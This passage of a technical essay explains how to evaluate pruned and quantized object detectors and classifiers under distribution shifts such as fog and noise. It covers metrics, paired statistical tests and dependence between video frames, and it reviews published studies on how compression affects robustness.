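| --- | --- | --- |
| How well does the network that ships detect objects in these conditions? | Score under shift | 0.22 |
| How much better would the original do there? | Gap under shift | 0.08 |
| Did the clean test understate the cost of compression? | Difference in excess error | −0.02, so no |
| How much of its clean performance does each model keep? | rPC | 55%, against 60% for the original |

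Developers should always report the absolute score under shift, because a pedestrian in fog is at risk from what the network misses in fog, however well it performs in sunshine. The other figures can't replace it. If the original scored 0.02 in dense fog and the compressed model 0.01, the gap would be only 0.01, even though both models would miss nearly everything. In Hasan and Peng's tests, the network with the smallest typical relative drop (12%) didn't have the lowest error under corruption on any of the four datasets. Michaelis and colleagues rank detectors by mPC but also require the clean score and rPC, so that readers can tell whether a gain came from a better detector overall or from better resistance to corruption.

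### Prune potential

For pruning, one can also turn the question around and ask how much of the network could go before the loss exceeded a fixed margin. Liebenwein and colleagues call this the prune potential:

$$P(\theta,\mathcal D)=\max_{m}\left(1-\frac{\lVert m\rVert_0}{\lVert\theta\rVert_0}\right)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\mathcal D}(m\odot\hat\theta)-L_{\mathcal D}(\theta)\le\delta$$

The mask *m* has a 1 for each weight kept and a 0 for each weight removed, and $\lVert m\rVert_0$ counts the ones. The weights after retraining are $\hat\theta$. The condition compares the pruned network's error with the original's on the same data $\mathcal D$, which can be clean or shifted. They set the margin δ at 0.5 percentage points; other margins changed the values but not the trends. Trying every mask is infeasible, so they prune and retrain in rounds and take the largest prune ratio that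 stays within the margin.

Suppose the invented compressed model is the last of four rounds that each removed 40% of the remaining weights:

| Prune ratio | Clean mAP | mAP under shift | Difference in excess error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.499 | 0.297 | 0.002 |
| 64% | 0.496 | 0.280 | 0.016 |
| 78.4% | 0.470 | 0.255 | 0.015 |
| 87.0% | 0.400 | 0.220 | −0.020 |

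With a margin of 0.005, the prune potential is 64% on clean data but only 40% under shift. A developer who pruned to 64% based on the clean test would lose 0.004 on clean images and 0.020 on shifted ones. In the last row, taken alone, pruning appears to make the detector slightly more robust only because its clean score collapsed.

Like the gap, prune potential does not measure how well the original network performs. If a shift is so severe that the original scores 0.004, every pruned network is within 0.005 of it, and prune potential reaches its maximum.

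### The worst class

Averages over classes hide losses too, so developers should report the score of the worst class. Suppose the invented detector has four classes, with these average precisions under shift:

| | Cars | Trucks | Cyclists | Pedestrians | mAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Compressed model | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

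The worst-class score falls only from 0.12 to 0.10 because the cyclist score was already low, while the pedestrian score falls by 0.15, more than half its value. Seeing both problems requires the lowest score and the largest loss in any class. With many classes, the largest loss is partly luck, since some class will always have an unlucky set of images. Developers should check that class on fresh images before trying to fix it. The same method works for other groups, such as small or distant objects.

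### How often the two models disagree

Two models can have the same accuracy and still give different answers. As *Smaller Models, Unexpected Costs* (2026) points out, two models that each get half of a set of yes-or-no questions right might disagree on all of them. The disagreement rate, or flip rate, is the share of inputs on which the compressed model's answer differs from the original's:

$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\left[\hat y_i^{\text{compressed}}\neq\hat y_i^{\text{original}}\right]$$

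Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, compared image classifiers with versions that standard conversion software had quantized to INT8. One quantized version of ResNet 50 lost only 0.15 percentage points of accuracy on 7,854 images, but its answers differed from the original's on 4.07% of them, or about 320. Accuracy fell so little because the quantized version corrected 102 of the original's errors while introducing 114 new ones. The remaining changes, about 100, were from one wrong answer to another.

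Some studies, including *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024), count only changes between right and wrong, leaving out changes from one wrong answer to another. By that definition, Rane's figure would be about 2.8%. In compressed language models, the paper found that up to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong where accuracy had moved by no more than 2%.

*HiFA4* (2026), a paper on 4-bit language models, counts new errors separately from corrections. It argues that corrections are often lucky changes in borderline cases, while new errors show a lost ability. Rane's results suggest that many new errors are borderline too. In a small image classifier called DeiT, tested on ordinary photographs, 84% of the flips fell in the tenth of images where the original model's top two classes were closest in probability. Fog and noise probably bring more images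 close to a tie, so developers should measure disagreement on the shifted data as well. Liebenwein and colleagues did this for pruned networks by adding random noise to 1,000 test images 100 times and counting how often the pruned and original networks gave the same label.

A low flip rate only shows that the compressed model is close to the original, which may itself be wrong. (Nor does it cover confidence scores, which need a measure such as expected calibration error.)

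For a detector, developers can record whether each model finds each labelled object at the confidence threshold the vehicle will use. They should count false alarms separately, since a model can find more pedestrians by also reporting many that aren't there.

### Paired tests

Such records also allow a much sharper statistical test than comparing two averages. Suppose the test set contains 2,000 pedestrians, each in a different foggy street:

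| | Compressed model finds | Compressed model misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model finds | 1,100 | 60 |
| Original model misses | 30 | 810 |

The original finds 58.0% of them and the compressed model 56.5%. If each model had seen its own 2,000 pedestrians, a gap of 1.5 percentage points would be well within chance, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 4.6. But both models saw the same pedestrians, and the 1,910 cases in which they did equally well or badly can't tell us which is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 90. If compression were as likely to help as to harm, these should split about evenly, and the test measures how far they are from doing so:

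$$\chi^2=\frac{(60-30)^2}{60+30}=10.0$$

Chance alone would produce a value this large about 1.6 times in a thousand. A common correction for small counts subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring, which lowers the value to 9.3 and raises the probability to 2.2 in a thousand. *Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion for Fine-Grained Vegetation Community Classification* (2026) uses this correction, and switches to exact coin-toss probabilities when the two models differ in fewer than 25 cases. The paired 95% interval for the loss is 0.6 to 2.4 points, less than a third as wide as the unpaired one.

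Finding no significant loss doesn't show that there is none. With 200 pedestrians and a split of 6 to 3, the gap is again 1.5 points, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time. The interval runs from −1.4 to 4.4 points. The smallest loss a test can detect depends on the size of the test set and how often the models agree, as *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) explains.

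For a release decision, it is better to set a tolerable loss in advance and check whether the whole interval lies within it. Rane calls two models equivalent only if the paired 95% interval lies within ±1 point. The compressed model in the example fails this test. If the models differ in 4.5% of cases, as they do in this example, it takes about 1,700 cases to narrow the interval to ±1 point and 6,900 to reach ±0.5, the margin used for prune potential. These are minimums because the measured difference will rarely be exactly zero.

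McNemar's test requires each case to be marked right or wrong, which mAP doesn't do. For mAP, developers can use a paired bootstrap. They draw images at random from the test set, with replacement, until they have a set of the original size, then compute the difference between the two models' mAPs on it. They repeat this a few thousand times, and the range containing the middle 95% of the differences is the 95% confidence interval. If they compute all four scores each time, the same procedure gives an interval for the difference in excess error.

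### Why video frames don't count separately

All these calculations assume independent cases. If the 2,000 cases came from video, the 60 might be three pedestrians followed for 20 frames each, and the 30 might be two followed for 15 frames each. The evidence would then be closer to three cases against two, which are too few to show a difference.

How much this matters depends on how similar the frames are. *You Should Be Properly Scoring Your Odometry* (2026), on estimating a vehicle's position, gives an example of 1,000 successive scans whose errors have a correlation of 0.99 from one scan to the next. The confidence interval that accounts for this correlation is thirteen times as wide as the one that assumes independence, so the 1,000 scans carry about as much information as six independent ones. The effect was smaller in *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026), which has 27,000 trials from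 704 videos. Its intervals became up to 2.12 times as wide when it resampled whole videos instead of trials.

Frames from the same recording are dependent, so the usual remedy is to resample whole recordings. The validation set of the driving dataset nuScenes has 6,019 labelled frames, but they come from 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each, and *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) resamples scenes. Scenes from the same drive share a street, a camera and the weather, so *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) also resamples whole driving logs. When it did, some of the changes it measured in driving software could no longer be distinguished from zero. If simulated corruptions turn one photograph into 75 degraded versions, those versions still show one scene and should also stay together in every resample.

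### When no failure turns up

If the compressed model passes all *n* independent test cases, its true failure rate *p* could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. This bound comes from setting the probability of seeing no failures, $(1-p)^n$, to 5% and solving for *p*. For example, after 300 foggy crossings without a missed pedestrian, the true rate could still be 1 in 100. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 crossings without a miss, and a single miss raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

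The same arithmetic explains why test driving alone can't establish that a car is safe. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* cites a RAND Corporation study which found that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show a rate below 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. For video, *n* has to be the number of independent recordings. The nuScenes validation set has 150 scenes, so a model with no failures on it has only been shown to fail in fewer than 2% of scenes. Counting frames instead would give a misleadingly low bound of 0.05% per frame.

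The bound also covers only failures that the test could have detected. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which applies the rule to drug trials, considers how thorough the methods for finding harm were before accepting a count of zero. For a detector, the equivalent check is whether the labels include the pedestrians who were hardest to see.

### Repeating the compression

A confidence interval from resampled test images shows how much the result depends on the choice of those images, but not how much it depends on randomness in building the model. Retraining after pruning depends on a random seed, which determines the order of the images and other random choices, and post-training quantization depends on which images are in the calibration set. Rane quantized ResNet 50 twice by the same procedure, using a different set of 256 calibration images each time. The two versions disagreed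 on 3.44% of the test images, nearly as often as the first disagreed with the original model.

Scores for single classes vary more than averages, so a worst-class score from a single build is unreliable. When Yuan and colleagues ran 6-bit quantization on the classifier MobileNetV2 50 times, with new seeds and calibration sets, the average accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.07 percentage points. For the ten classes they list, it was between 1.1 and 2.5 points. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so each image changes a class's accuracy by 2 points.

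Liebenwein and colleagues ran each experiment three times, enough to notice large variation but not to measure it well. Suppose developers build the invented compressed model five times, and it scores 0.40 on clean images every time but 0.20, 0.21, 0.22, 0.23 and 0.24 under shift. The difference in excess error then ranges from 0 to −0.04, so whether the compressed model loses less than the original depends on the build. The gap under shift is at least 0.06 in all five builds.

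Developers can check whether a compression procedure is reliable by repeating the build and comparing scores. The vehicle runs only one of those builds, so they also need to test the exact file that will ship, and test again whenever they rebuild it. Picking the best of five builds by test score is another case of leakage through selection, so they need to test the chosen build on a fresh set of images.

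## Testing pruned networks

Researchers who have compared pruned and unpruned networks on corrupted images disagree about how pruning affects robustness. Two of the main studies found that it makes image classifiers more fragile. A third found that some kinds of pruning make them more robust, and a fourth found almost no effect at prune ratios up to 70%. These studies relied almost entirely on everyday photographs or tiny images, so their results may not hold for street scenes.

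### Which images a pruned network gets wrong

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 unpruned ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet and 30 pruned ones at each of four pruning ratios. They used gradual magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights step by step during training. With 30 networks per group, a single unusually good or bad training run can't determine the result.

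| Prune ratio | Images whose usual answer changed (of 50,000) | Classes affected (of 1,000) | Clean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 76.7% |
| 30% | 1,819 | 68 | 76.5% |
| 50% | 2,193 | 170 | 75.9% |
| 70% | 3,073 | 372 | 75.0% |
| 90% | 5,136 | 637 | 72.6% |

A class counts as affected if its accuracy changed significantly more or less than the overall accuracy did. Some classes gained accuracy and others lost it, but the average loss was far larger than the average gain. An image counts as changed if the most common prediction among the 30 pruned networks differs from that among the 30 original networks.

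Both counts include many differences due to chance. With 1,000 classes and a 5% significance level, about 50 classes would look affected even if pruning did nothing. Hooker and colleagues also tested networks converted to 16-bit floating point, which lost only 0.03 percentage points of accuracy, and still found 58 affected classes and 2,019 changed images. The results at a prune ratio of 30% are no worse than these, but the results at 70% and 90% are clearly worse.

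The changed images were already hard for unpruned networks, which correctly classified only 39.8% of the images that changed at 90% pruning, against 81.2% of the others. To find out why, Hooker and colleagues had 85 volunteers describe 1,230 images without knowing which had changed. Of the changed images, 44% required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the rest. Several objects appeared in 59% of the changed images (against 40%), and 20% had a wrong or inadequate label (against 9%). Some of the apparent damage is therefore harmless, because if a photograph shows both a canoe and a paddle, switching from one answer to the other isn't much of a mistake. Fine distinctions matter more on the road, where a network may have to tell a cyclist from a pedestrian pushing a bicycle.

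Pruning had much less effect on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten classes. At a prune ratio of 90%, it affected two classes and changed the usual prediction on 2.2% of the images, compared with 10.3% on ImageNet. Hooker and colleagues suspect that the network had more weights than such an easy task needs.

### Noise does most of the damage

The same study tested the pruned ImageNet classifiers on ImageNet-C and averaged the results over severities. The last two columns below give the difference in excess error, calculated from the published accuracies as the accuracy lost to pruning on ImageNet-C minus the accuracy lost to pruning on clean images.

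| Corruption | Original | 70% pruned | 90% pruned | Difference in excess error, 70% | Difference in excess error, 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.7% | 75.0% | 72.6% | – | – |
| Brightness | 69.5% | 67.5% | 64.1% | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Fog | 56.2% | 54.5% | 50.4% | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Contrast | 42.3% | 41.3% | 38.0% | −0.7 | 0.2 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 40.9% | 38.8% | 36.9% | 0.5 | −0.1 |
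| Gaussian noise | 45.4% | 42.0% | 32.9% | 1.8 | 8.5 |
| Shot noise | 43.8% | 39.9% | 30.8% | 2.3 | 8.9 |
| Impulse noise | 42.2% | 37.9% | 25.3% | 2.7 | 12.9 |

Hooker and colleagues conclude that pruning greatly amplifies sensitivity to corruption. For noise, that is plainly true. For the other nine corruptions in their detailed results, the difference in excess error at 90% pruning is never more than 2 points. Their own figures look more alarming because they are relative to the original's accuracy on the same corruption. By that measure frosted-glass blur costs the pruned network 10%, but this is a loss of 4.0 points, and the network had already lost 4.1 points on clean images. (The 40% drop that the text of the paper attributes to shot noise belongs to impulse noise in its table.)

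Pruning this classifier to 90% reduced its performance on clean images by about two thirds as much as in simulated fog, but only a quarter as much as under impulse noise. Testing only on clean images would therefore have understated the loss in both conditions, especially under impulse noise.

Another test used ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs chosen because classifiers fail on them. Pruning lowered accuracy from 0.89% to 0.36%, a relative drop of 60%, or from about 67 correct answers to 27. The network was already wrong more than 99% of the time before pruning, so this drop is weak evidence about pruning's effects.

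### Prune potential on corrupted images

Liebenwein and colleagues measured the prune potential of nine networks, using their margin of half a percentage point. Six were classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, and two were classifiers trained on ImageNet. The ninth, DeepLabV3, assigns a class to every pixel and was trained on the everyday photographs of Pascal VOC. They compared four pruning methods. Two remove single weights, one choosing them by size alone and the other by size times the signal that arrives on sample images. The other two do the same for whole filters. After every round of pruning, they repeated the full original training schedule, which for ResNet20 is 182 epochs (passes through the training images). They applied all corruptions at severity 3.

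The table gives the prune potential for the two methods that prune by size alone. "Corrupted" is the average over the corruptions, and "worst" is the lowest value for any single corruption.

| Network | Weights, clean | Weights, corrupted | Weights, worst | Filters, clean | Filters, corrupted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet20 | 84.9% | 66.7% | 0% | 65.0% | 55.3% |
| ResNet56 | 94.6% | 82.3% | 4.6% | 86.6% | 64.8% |
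| ResNet110 | 96.3% | 77.9% | 0% | 88.1% | 68.5% |
| VGG16 | 98.0% | 80.9% | 0% | 85.4% | 66.3% |
| DenseNet22 | 79.8% | 76.0% | 24.9% | 47.4% | 58.2% |
| WRN16-8 | 98.0% | 95.7% | 90.0% | 86.2% | 75.7% |
| ResNet18 (ImageNet) | 85.8% | 63.6% | 0% | 13.7% | 13.5% |
| ResNet101 (ImageNet) | 81.6% | 76.8% | 0% | 53.1% | 33.5% |
| DeepLabV3 (Pascal VOC) | 58.9% | 11.6% | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |

The differences are larger when measured by how many weights remain, which is the number that matters for the vehicle's computer. VGG16 needed 2% of its weights on clean images and an average of 19% on corrupted images, nearly ten times as many. WRN16-8, a network with few layers but many channels in each, needed 2% on clean images and only about 4% on corrupted ones.

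The average isn't a safe prune ratio either. A worst value of 0% means that even the lightest pruning tested lowered performance by more than half a point under at least one corruption. For ResNet20, the damaging corruptions were Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, the same three that stand out in Hooker and colleagues' data. Under JPEG compression, the pruned network behaved much as it did on clean images. DeepLabV3 tolerated the least pruning and is the closest of these networks to what a car uses, though it is only one network.

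Some of these numbers are very uncertain. The 24.9% for DenseNet22 is an average over three repeats with a standard deviation of 35.2, which would result if two repeats gave 0% and the third about 75%. Using a fixed margin causes this spread. If accuracy declines slowly as pruning proceeds, a shift of a few tenths of a point can greatly change how much pruning it takes to cross the margin.

The difference in excess error, averaged over corruptions, is steadier. For ResNet20 it grew with the prune ratio, reaching about 2 points for weight pruning and 3 for filter pruning. For WRN16-8 and ResNet101 it hardly grew. For DeepLabV3 with filter pruning it was negative. Liebenwein and colleagues rightly dismiss this result because filter pruning had already damaged the network's performance on clean images.

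The pruned classifiers remained similar to their originals. When Liebenwein and colleagues added random noise to test images, a pruned network agreed with its original more often than a separately trained, unpruned network did. They also blanked out all pixels except the 10% that mattered most to the original. Unlike the separately trained network, the pruned networks could still classify these images confidently. The original's weaknesses are therefore a reasonable first guess at those of its pruned version, and testing with noise is the obvious way to look for new ones.

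### Liebenwein and colleagues' four guidelines

From these results the study derives four rules:

1. Don't prune if unexpected shifts may occur in use.
2. Prune moderately if you know some of the shifts when you train and prune.
3. Prune to the full extent if you can account for all of them.
4. Augment the data during retraining (add altered copies of the images) to raise the prune potential.

Taken literally, the first rule forbids pruning for any car, since no developer can rule out unexpected conditions on public roads. The data show only that the prune potential on clean images is a poor guide to how much one can safely remove. WRN16-8 could lose 90% of its weights and stay within half a point of the original under every corruption tested. The rule also applies only if the developer could ship the original instead. If the vehicle's computer can't run it, the alternative to pruning is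 another small network, which the study doesn't show to be any more robust.

Another CIFAR-10 experiment supports the other rules. Liebenwein and colleagues trained and retrained networks on some of the corruptions and tested them on the rest. This worked well with weight pruning. ResNet20's average prune potential on the held-out corruptions was 84.7%, about what it had been on clean images, and its worst value rose from 0% to 72.6%. However, all four groups of corruption appeared in both the training and test sets, so the network had trained on shot and impulse noise before it was tested on Gaussian noise. This is a generous version of partial knowledge, and the experiment doesn't show what "moderately" means when the new condition is unlike any in training.

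Filter pruning, the kind that speeds up networks on ordinary chips, did worse. Removing the smallest filters from VGG16 left the worst prune potential at 0% even for corruptions the network had trained on, which contradicts the third rule. Augmentation also did not always raise the prune potential. With augmentation, the average prune potential on held-out corruptions was 41.5% for VGG16 and 34.4% for ResNet20, both lower than without it. This comparison is rough, because the test corruptions differ and the unpruned network trained with augmentation is presumably harder to match. Augmentation may still be worth using as a repair, since it can improve the pruned network's accuracy in bad conditions even while lowering its prune potential.

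### Pruning that matched or beat the original

In *A Winning Hand*, Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021) suspected that the earlier studies had used unsuitable pruning methods. They compared six methods on CIFAR-10, using five networks and prune ratios from 50% to 95%, and built each combination five times. All six methods remove individual weights, so the savings depend on special hardware, as the researchers acknowledge.

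Two of the methods are traditional. One, fine-tuning, prunes a trained network once and then trains it a little longer at a low learning rate (the size of the steps by which training changes the weights). The other is gradual magnitude pruning, which Hooker and colleagues had used.

Two more pruning methods use rewinding. In each of many rounds, they remove 20% of the remaining weights and retrain from an early point in training. Weight rewinding resets the surviving weights to their values at that point. Learning-rate rewinding keeps their current values and restarts only the learning-rate schedule, so that training begins with large steps again.

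The last two, edge-popup and biprop, never train the weights. They start from a large network with random weights and use the training images only to decide which weights to keep. Even so, the resulting networks came within a few points of accuracy of normally trained ones on clean images.

Both traditional methods lost accuracy on corrupted images, especially at high prune ratios, as in the earlier studies. The other four generally matched the original or beat it. These are the results for ResNet-18, averaged over all corruptions and severities:

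| | Clean, about 80% pruned | Corrupted, about 80% pruned | Clean, 95% pruned | Corrupted, 95% pruned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original (unpruned) | 95.1% | 73.7% | 95.1% | 73.7% |
| Learning-rate rewinding | 95.6% | 75.7% | 95.7% | 75.6% |
| Weight rewinding | 94.9% | 74.4% | 95.1% | 74.3% |
| Edge-popup | 94.4% | 74.4% | 92.7% | 73.4% |
| Biprop | 94.1% | 74.3% | 92.1% | 73.4% |

Learning-rate rewinding removed 95% of the weights and gained 1.9 points on corrupted images. The other gains were under one point, and edge-popup and biprop scored slightly below the original network at 95% sparsity. These two methods gained considerably more in some of the other networks.

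Because the 15 corruptions might favour certain methods, Diffenderfer and colleagues also added single wave patterns to the images, from broad bands to fine stripes. In a small network called Conv8, pruned to 80%, the traditional methods raised the error rate by up to 10 points for some patterns. Rewinding lowered it for many patterns, and edge-popup and biprop lowered it for nearly all, by as much as 50 points for some.

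The paper's most informative experiment changes fine-tuning into learning-rate rewinding one step at a time, keeping the network (ResNet-18), data and prune ratio (95%) fixed. Fine-tuning for longer than usual gave 70.9% accuracy on corrupted images. Restarting the learning rate raised this to 72.6%, and spreading the pruning over four or more rounds raised it to at least 75%. Changing the retraining alone therefore took the pruned network from almost 3 points below the unpruned network to more than 1 point above it.

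It also takes far more training, about 2,080 epochs over thirteen rounds of rewinding, compared with 160 for the original network. Learning-rate rewinding keeps training the same weights throughout, and an unpruned network trained for as long might have improved too. Weight rewinding is a partial check, because it discards the trained values after each round, so the final weights have had roughly one normal training run. It gained only 0.6 points. So I think the result is good evidence that heavy pruning needn't harm average robustness, but weaker evidence that pruning itself improves it.

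### No harm up to a prune ratio of 70%

Mitra and colleagues also used CIFAR-10, with prune ratios from 10% to 70%, and retrained each pruned network for 40 epochs at the lowest learning rate. They tested three pruning methods, each on two networks: removing the smallest weights, removing the smallest filters, and removing channels whose scaling factors had been pushed towards zero during training. They averaged accuracy over all the corruptions at each severity.

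In five of the six cases, pruned networks did about as well as the originals, or slightly better, on corrupted images at every severity. The exception was channel pruning of ResNet-164, where accuracy began to fall at a prune ratio of about 60%. The detailed results only support the claim that pruned networks are no less robust to corruption, which is weaker than the abstract's claim that pruning "substantially improves" robustness.

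The filter results are less impressive than they seem. In ResNet-110, Mitra and colleagues pruned filters only in the first layer of each block in the first of the network's three stages, where the filters are smallest. Given the network's standard dimensions, removing 70% of those filters removes only about 3% of all weights, which would be unlikely to do much harm.

They also measured confidence calibration, using the expected calibration error. To calculate it, they sorted a network's answers by confidence into ten groups of equal size, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps. If a network's average confidence in a group is 95% and it gets 90% of the answers right, the gap is 5 points. On clean images, weight pruning lowered the calibration error at every prune ratio. Filter pruning kept it at or below the unpruned network's level up to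 a ratio of 50%, and channel pruning did so up to 40% or 50%, with only small increases beyond that.

On corrupted images, too, the pruned networks were about as well calibrated as the originals or better. Some of the improvement may come from the pruned networks' 40 extra epochs of training. Both were still overconfident. At the highest severity, accuracy fell from over 90% to below 55%, and in the worst cases the calibration error rose to more than five times its value on clean images. A planner that trusted either network's confidence scores in those conditions would be badly misled.

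### Why the studies disagree

| | Data | Pruning and retraining | Highest prune ratio | Measure under corruption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hooker and colleagues | ImageNet | Gradual, during training | 90% | Accuracy for each corruption |
| Liebenwein and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ImageNet, Pascal VOC | Rounds, each with full retraining | About 98% | Prune potential for each corruption; average excess error |
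| Diffenderfer and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Six methods | 95% | Mainly average accuracy |
| Mitra and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Short retraining at a low learning rate | 70% | Average accuracy at each severity |

Mitra and colleagues' lower prune ratios probably explain most of their favorable robustness results. Their weight pruning is almost the same as the fine-tuning recipe in Diffenderfer and colleagues' *A Winning Hand*: 160 epochs of training, then pruning, then 40 epochs at the final learning rate, on the same data. That paper found that fine-tuning harms robustness, but mainly at higher ratios than Mitra and colleagues tested. The harm also rises steeply at high ratios in Hooker and colleagues' data, where the difference in excess error under Gaussian noise went from 1.8 points at 70% pruning to 8.5 at 90%.

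Different retraining methods can explain much of the gap between the results of Hooker and colleagues and those of Diffenderfer and colleagues. Diffenderfer and colleagues reproduced the loss of robustness with gradual pruning and avoided it with rewinding. But retraining can't explain the results of Liebenwein and colleagues, because they repeated the full training schedule after every pruning round while keeping the current weights, which is effectively learning-rate rewinding, and their networks still lost prune potential.

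Diffenderfer and colleagues reply that pruning harmed the smaller networks more in that study, and that a network must be large enough for its task before pruning. This explanation fits ResNet20, which has only about 270,000 weights, and ResNet18, which has to distinguish a thousand classes on ImageNet. It doesn't fit VGG16, which has about 15 million weights to WRN16-8's 11 million, yet lost 17 points of prune potential on the same ten classes where WRN16-8 lost 2.

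I suspect the measure matters more here. Suppose a pruned network gains 2 points on twelve corruptions and loses 3 points on the three kinds of noise. It beats the original by 1 point on average. But the prune potential is a separate limit for each corruption, so gains on the other twelve can't offset the losses on noise, which exceed the margin. Both papers could therefore be right about the same network. Calculating the prune potential for each corruption on Diffenderfer and colleagues' networks would show whether they are.

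For a vehicle, the limit for each corruption is more useful than an average, because a gain in snow doesn't help the network detect a pedestrian in a noisy image at night. The favourable results are also less reassuring because they come from 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, while the networks with harder tasks, ResNet18 on ImageNet and DeepLabV3, lost more prune potential than most of the others despite careful retraining.

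### Possible causes

Liebenwein and colleagues blame a loss of *implicit regularization*. Many different settings of the weights fit the training images equally well, and ordinary training tends to find one that also works on new images. This tendency seems to grow with the number of weights, so pruning might weaken it. Their evidence is that ResNet20 kept a prune potential of about 85% once they had trained it on corruptions. The remaining weights were evidently enough for a robust solution, and ordinary retraining had failed to find it. That points to training as the problem, rather than a lack of capacity, but it doesn't identify what changed in training. The robust networks with 5% of their weights in *A Winning Hand* also show that a small final number of weights isn't enough to cause the harm. (All of those began as large networks, though, so training still had many weights to choose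 from.)

Hooker and colleagues propose that a large network uses much of its capacity to remember unusual cases, and that pruning removes these first. The hard and ambiguous images in their volunteer study support this, as does a test on celebrity portraits, where rarer attributes were overrepresented among the images whose predictions changed after pruning. The hypothesis is less convincing as an explanation of noise sensitivity, because the original network had no noisy training images to remember. In the volunteer study, visibly degraded pictures were also no more common among the images whose predictions changed (13.7%) than among the others (14.4%). The hypothesis predicts a different kind of failure, such as a pruned detector missing a person in a wheelchair on a clear day, which adding noise or fog to ordinary street scenes won't reveal.

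Width is another possible explanation. Liebenwein and colleagues suggest that noise spreads out and does less harm in a network with many channels per layer, and that it has less opportunity to grow in one with fewer layers. Mitra and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the problems with channel pruning in ResNet-164, a deep, narrow network. VGG16 again doesn't fit the explanation well, since it has about as many layers as WRN16-8 and, like WRN16-8, up to 512 channels per layer.

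More recent work studies the *flatness* of the solution. A solution is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the training loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. Flatness is plausibly connected to noise tolerance. If a unit multiplies its input *x* by weights *w*, noise δ in the input changes the result by *w*·δ, and a change ε in the weights changes it by ε·*x*. The next layer receives only the changed result, so a network that tolerates one kind of change may well tolerate the other.

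Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, built a pruning method on this idea. It looks for weights θ that solve

$$\min_{\lVert\theta\rVert_0\le d}\;\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_2\le\rho}\;L(\theta+\epsilon)$$

Here *d* is the number of weights to keep and ρ limits the size of the disturbance ε. The method minimizes the highest loss near θ instead of the loss at θ. Each training step moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the undisturbed weights. The method also periodically makes a pruned copy of the network, keeping only the *d* largest weights, and then gently pulls the full network towards this copy. By the end of training, the weights due for removal are already close to zero, so removing them causes no sudden jump in the loss.

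Lee and colleagues report that SAFE found flatter solutions and more accurate sparse networks, which also held up against common image noise and wrong training labels. These results make flatness a promising remedy but are weaker evidence about the cause, because SAFE both flattens the solution and introduces pruning gradually, and either could help. *S2AP* (Piras, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies the same principle to the scores that decide which weights to keep. It improves resistance to deliberate attacks, but that improvement may not carry over to fog or sensor noise.

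Flatness might also explain why rewinding works, since large training steps tend to push a network out of narrow minima in the loss. This is a guess, and Diffenderfer and colleagues write that it remains unclear why only some pruning methods preserve robustness.

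## Testing quantized networks

Quantized networks fail under shift partly for different reasons than pruned ones. Their activation ranges usually come from a calibration set of a few hundred to a thousand ordinary images. These ranges stay fixed even if fog, darkness or camera noise changes the activations.

### Activations that no longer fit their range

Suppose the largest activation that a layer produces on the calibration images is 6.35. At 8 bits, the step size is 6.35/127 = 0.05. An activation of 2.03 becomes round(40.6) = 41, which represents 2.05, an error of 0.02. In a noisy image, the same unit might produce 8.00. That would need the integer 160, but the range ends at 127, so the network clips the value to 6.35. The error is 1.65, about 80 times the earlier rounding error.

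Fog can cause the opposite problem. Suppose one channel of the layer normally produces values from 0 to 2.50, and the low contrast of a foggy image shrinks them to between 0 and 0.60. Nothing clips, but the channel now uses 13 levels instead of 51. At 4 bits, where the step is 0.91, the channel drops from four levels to two. The original model doesn't have this problem because floating-point numbers keep their relative precision at small values.

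A wider quantization range prevents clipping but makes every step coarser. Yuan and colleagues compared several ways of setting the range on small CIFAR-10 classifiers with 4-bit weights and activations. For ResNet20, using the largest activation in the calibration set as the limit gave an average accuracy of 79.6%. Searching for the range with the smallest mean squared error, which may clip a few extreme values to make the steps finer, gave 88.1%. For the deeper ResNet44, the figures were 62.6% and 87.3%, and the first method's accuracy had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across calibration sets.

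The best measurements under shift come from Cha, Kwon and Lee (2026). *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration* tested ViT-B, a vision transformer (a network that splits an image into patches and relates them to one another), on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. With 6-bit weights and activations, clipping affected at most 0.1% of the activations examined, but a fifth of the channels lost at least half a bit of resolution, or about 30% of their levels. Each layer used a single step size, which couldn't fit channels whose ranges had shrunk by different amounts.

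To test this explanation, they shifted and rescaled the channels in the last four of the network's twelve blocks towards their calibration statistics just before rounding. Restoring the scale helped more where channels had lost resolution (2.7 points) than where they had lost none (1.0 points). With a similar correction at the final layer, the method raised the quantized network's accuracy from 47.7% to 54.4%. It also raised the full-precision network's accuracy by 3.8 points, so more than half of the quantized network's gain is probably unrelated to quantization.

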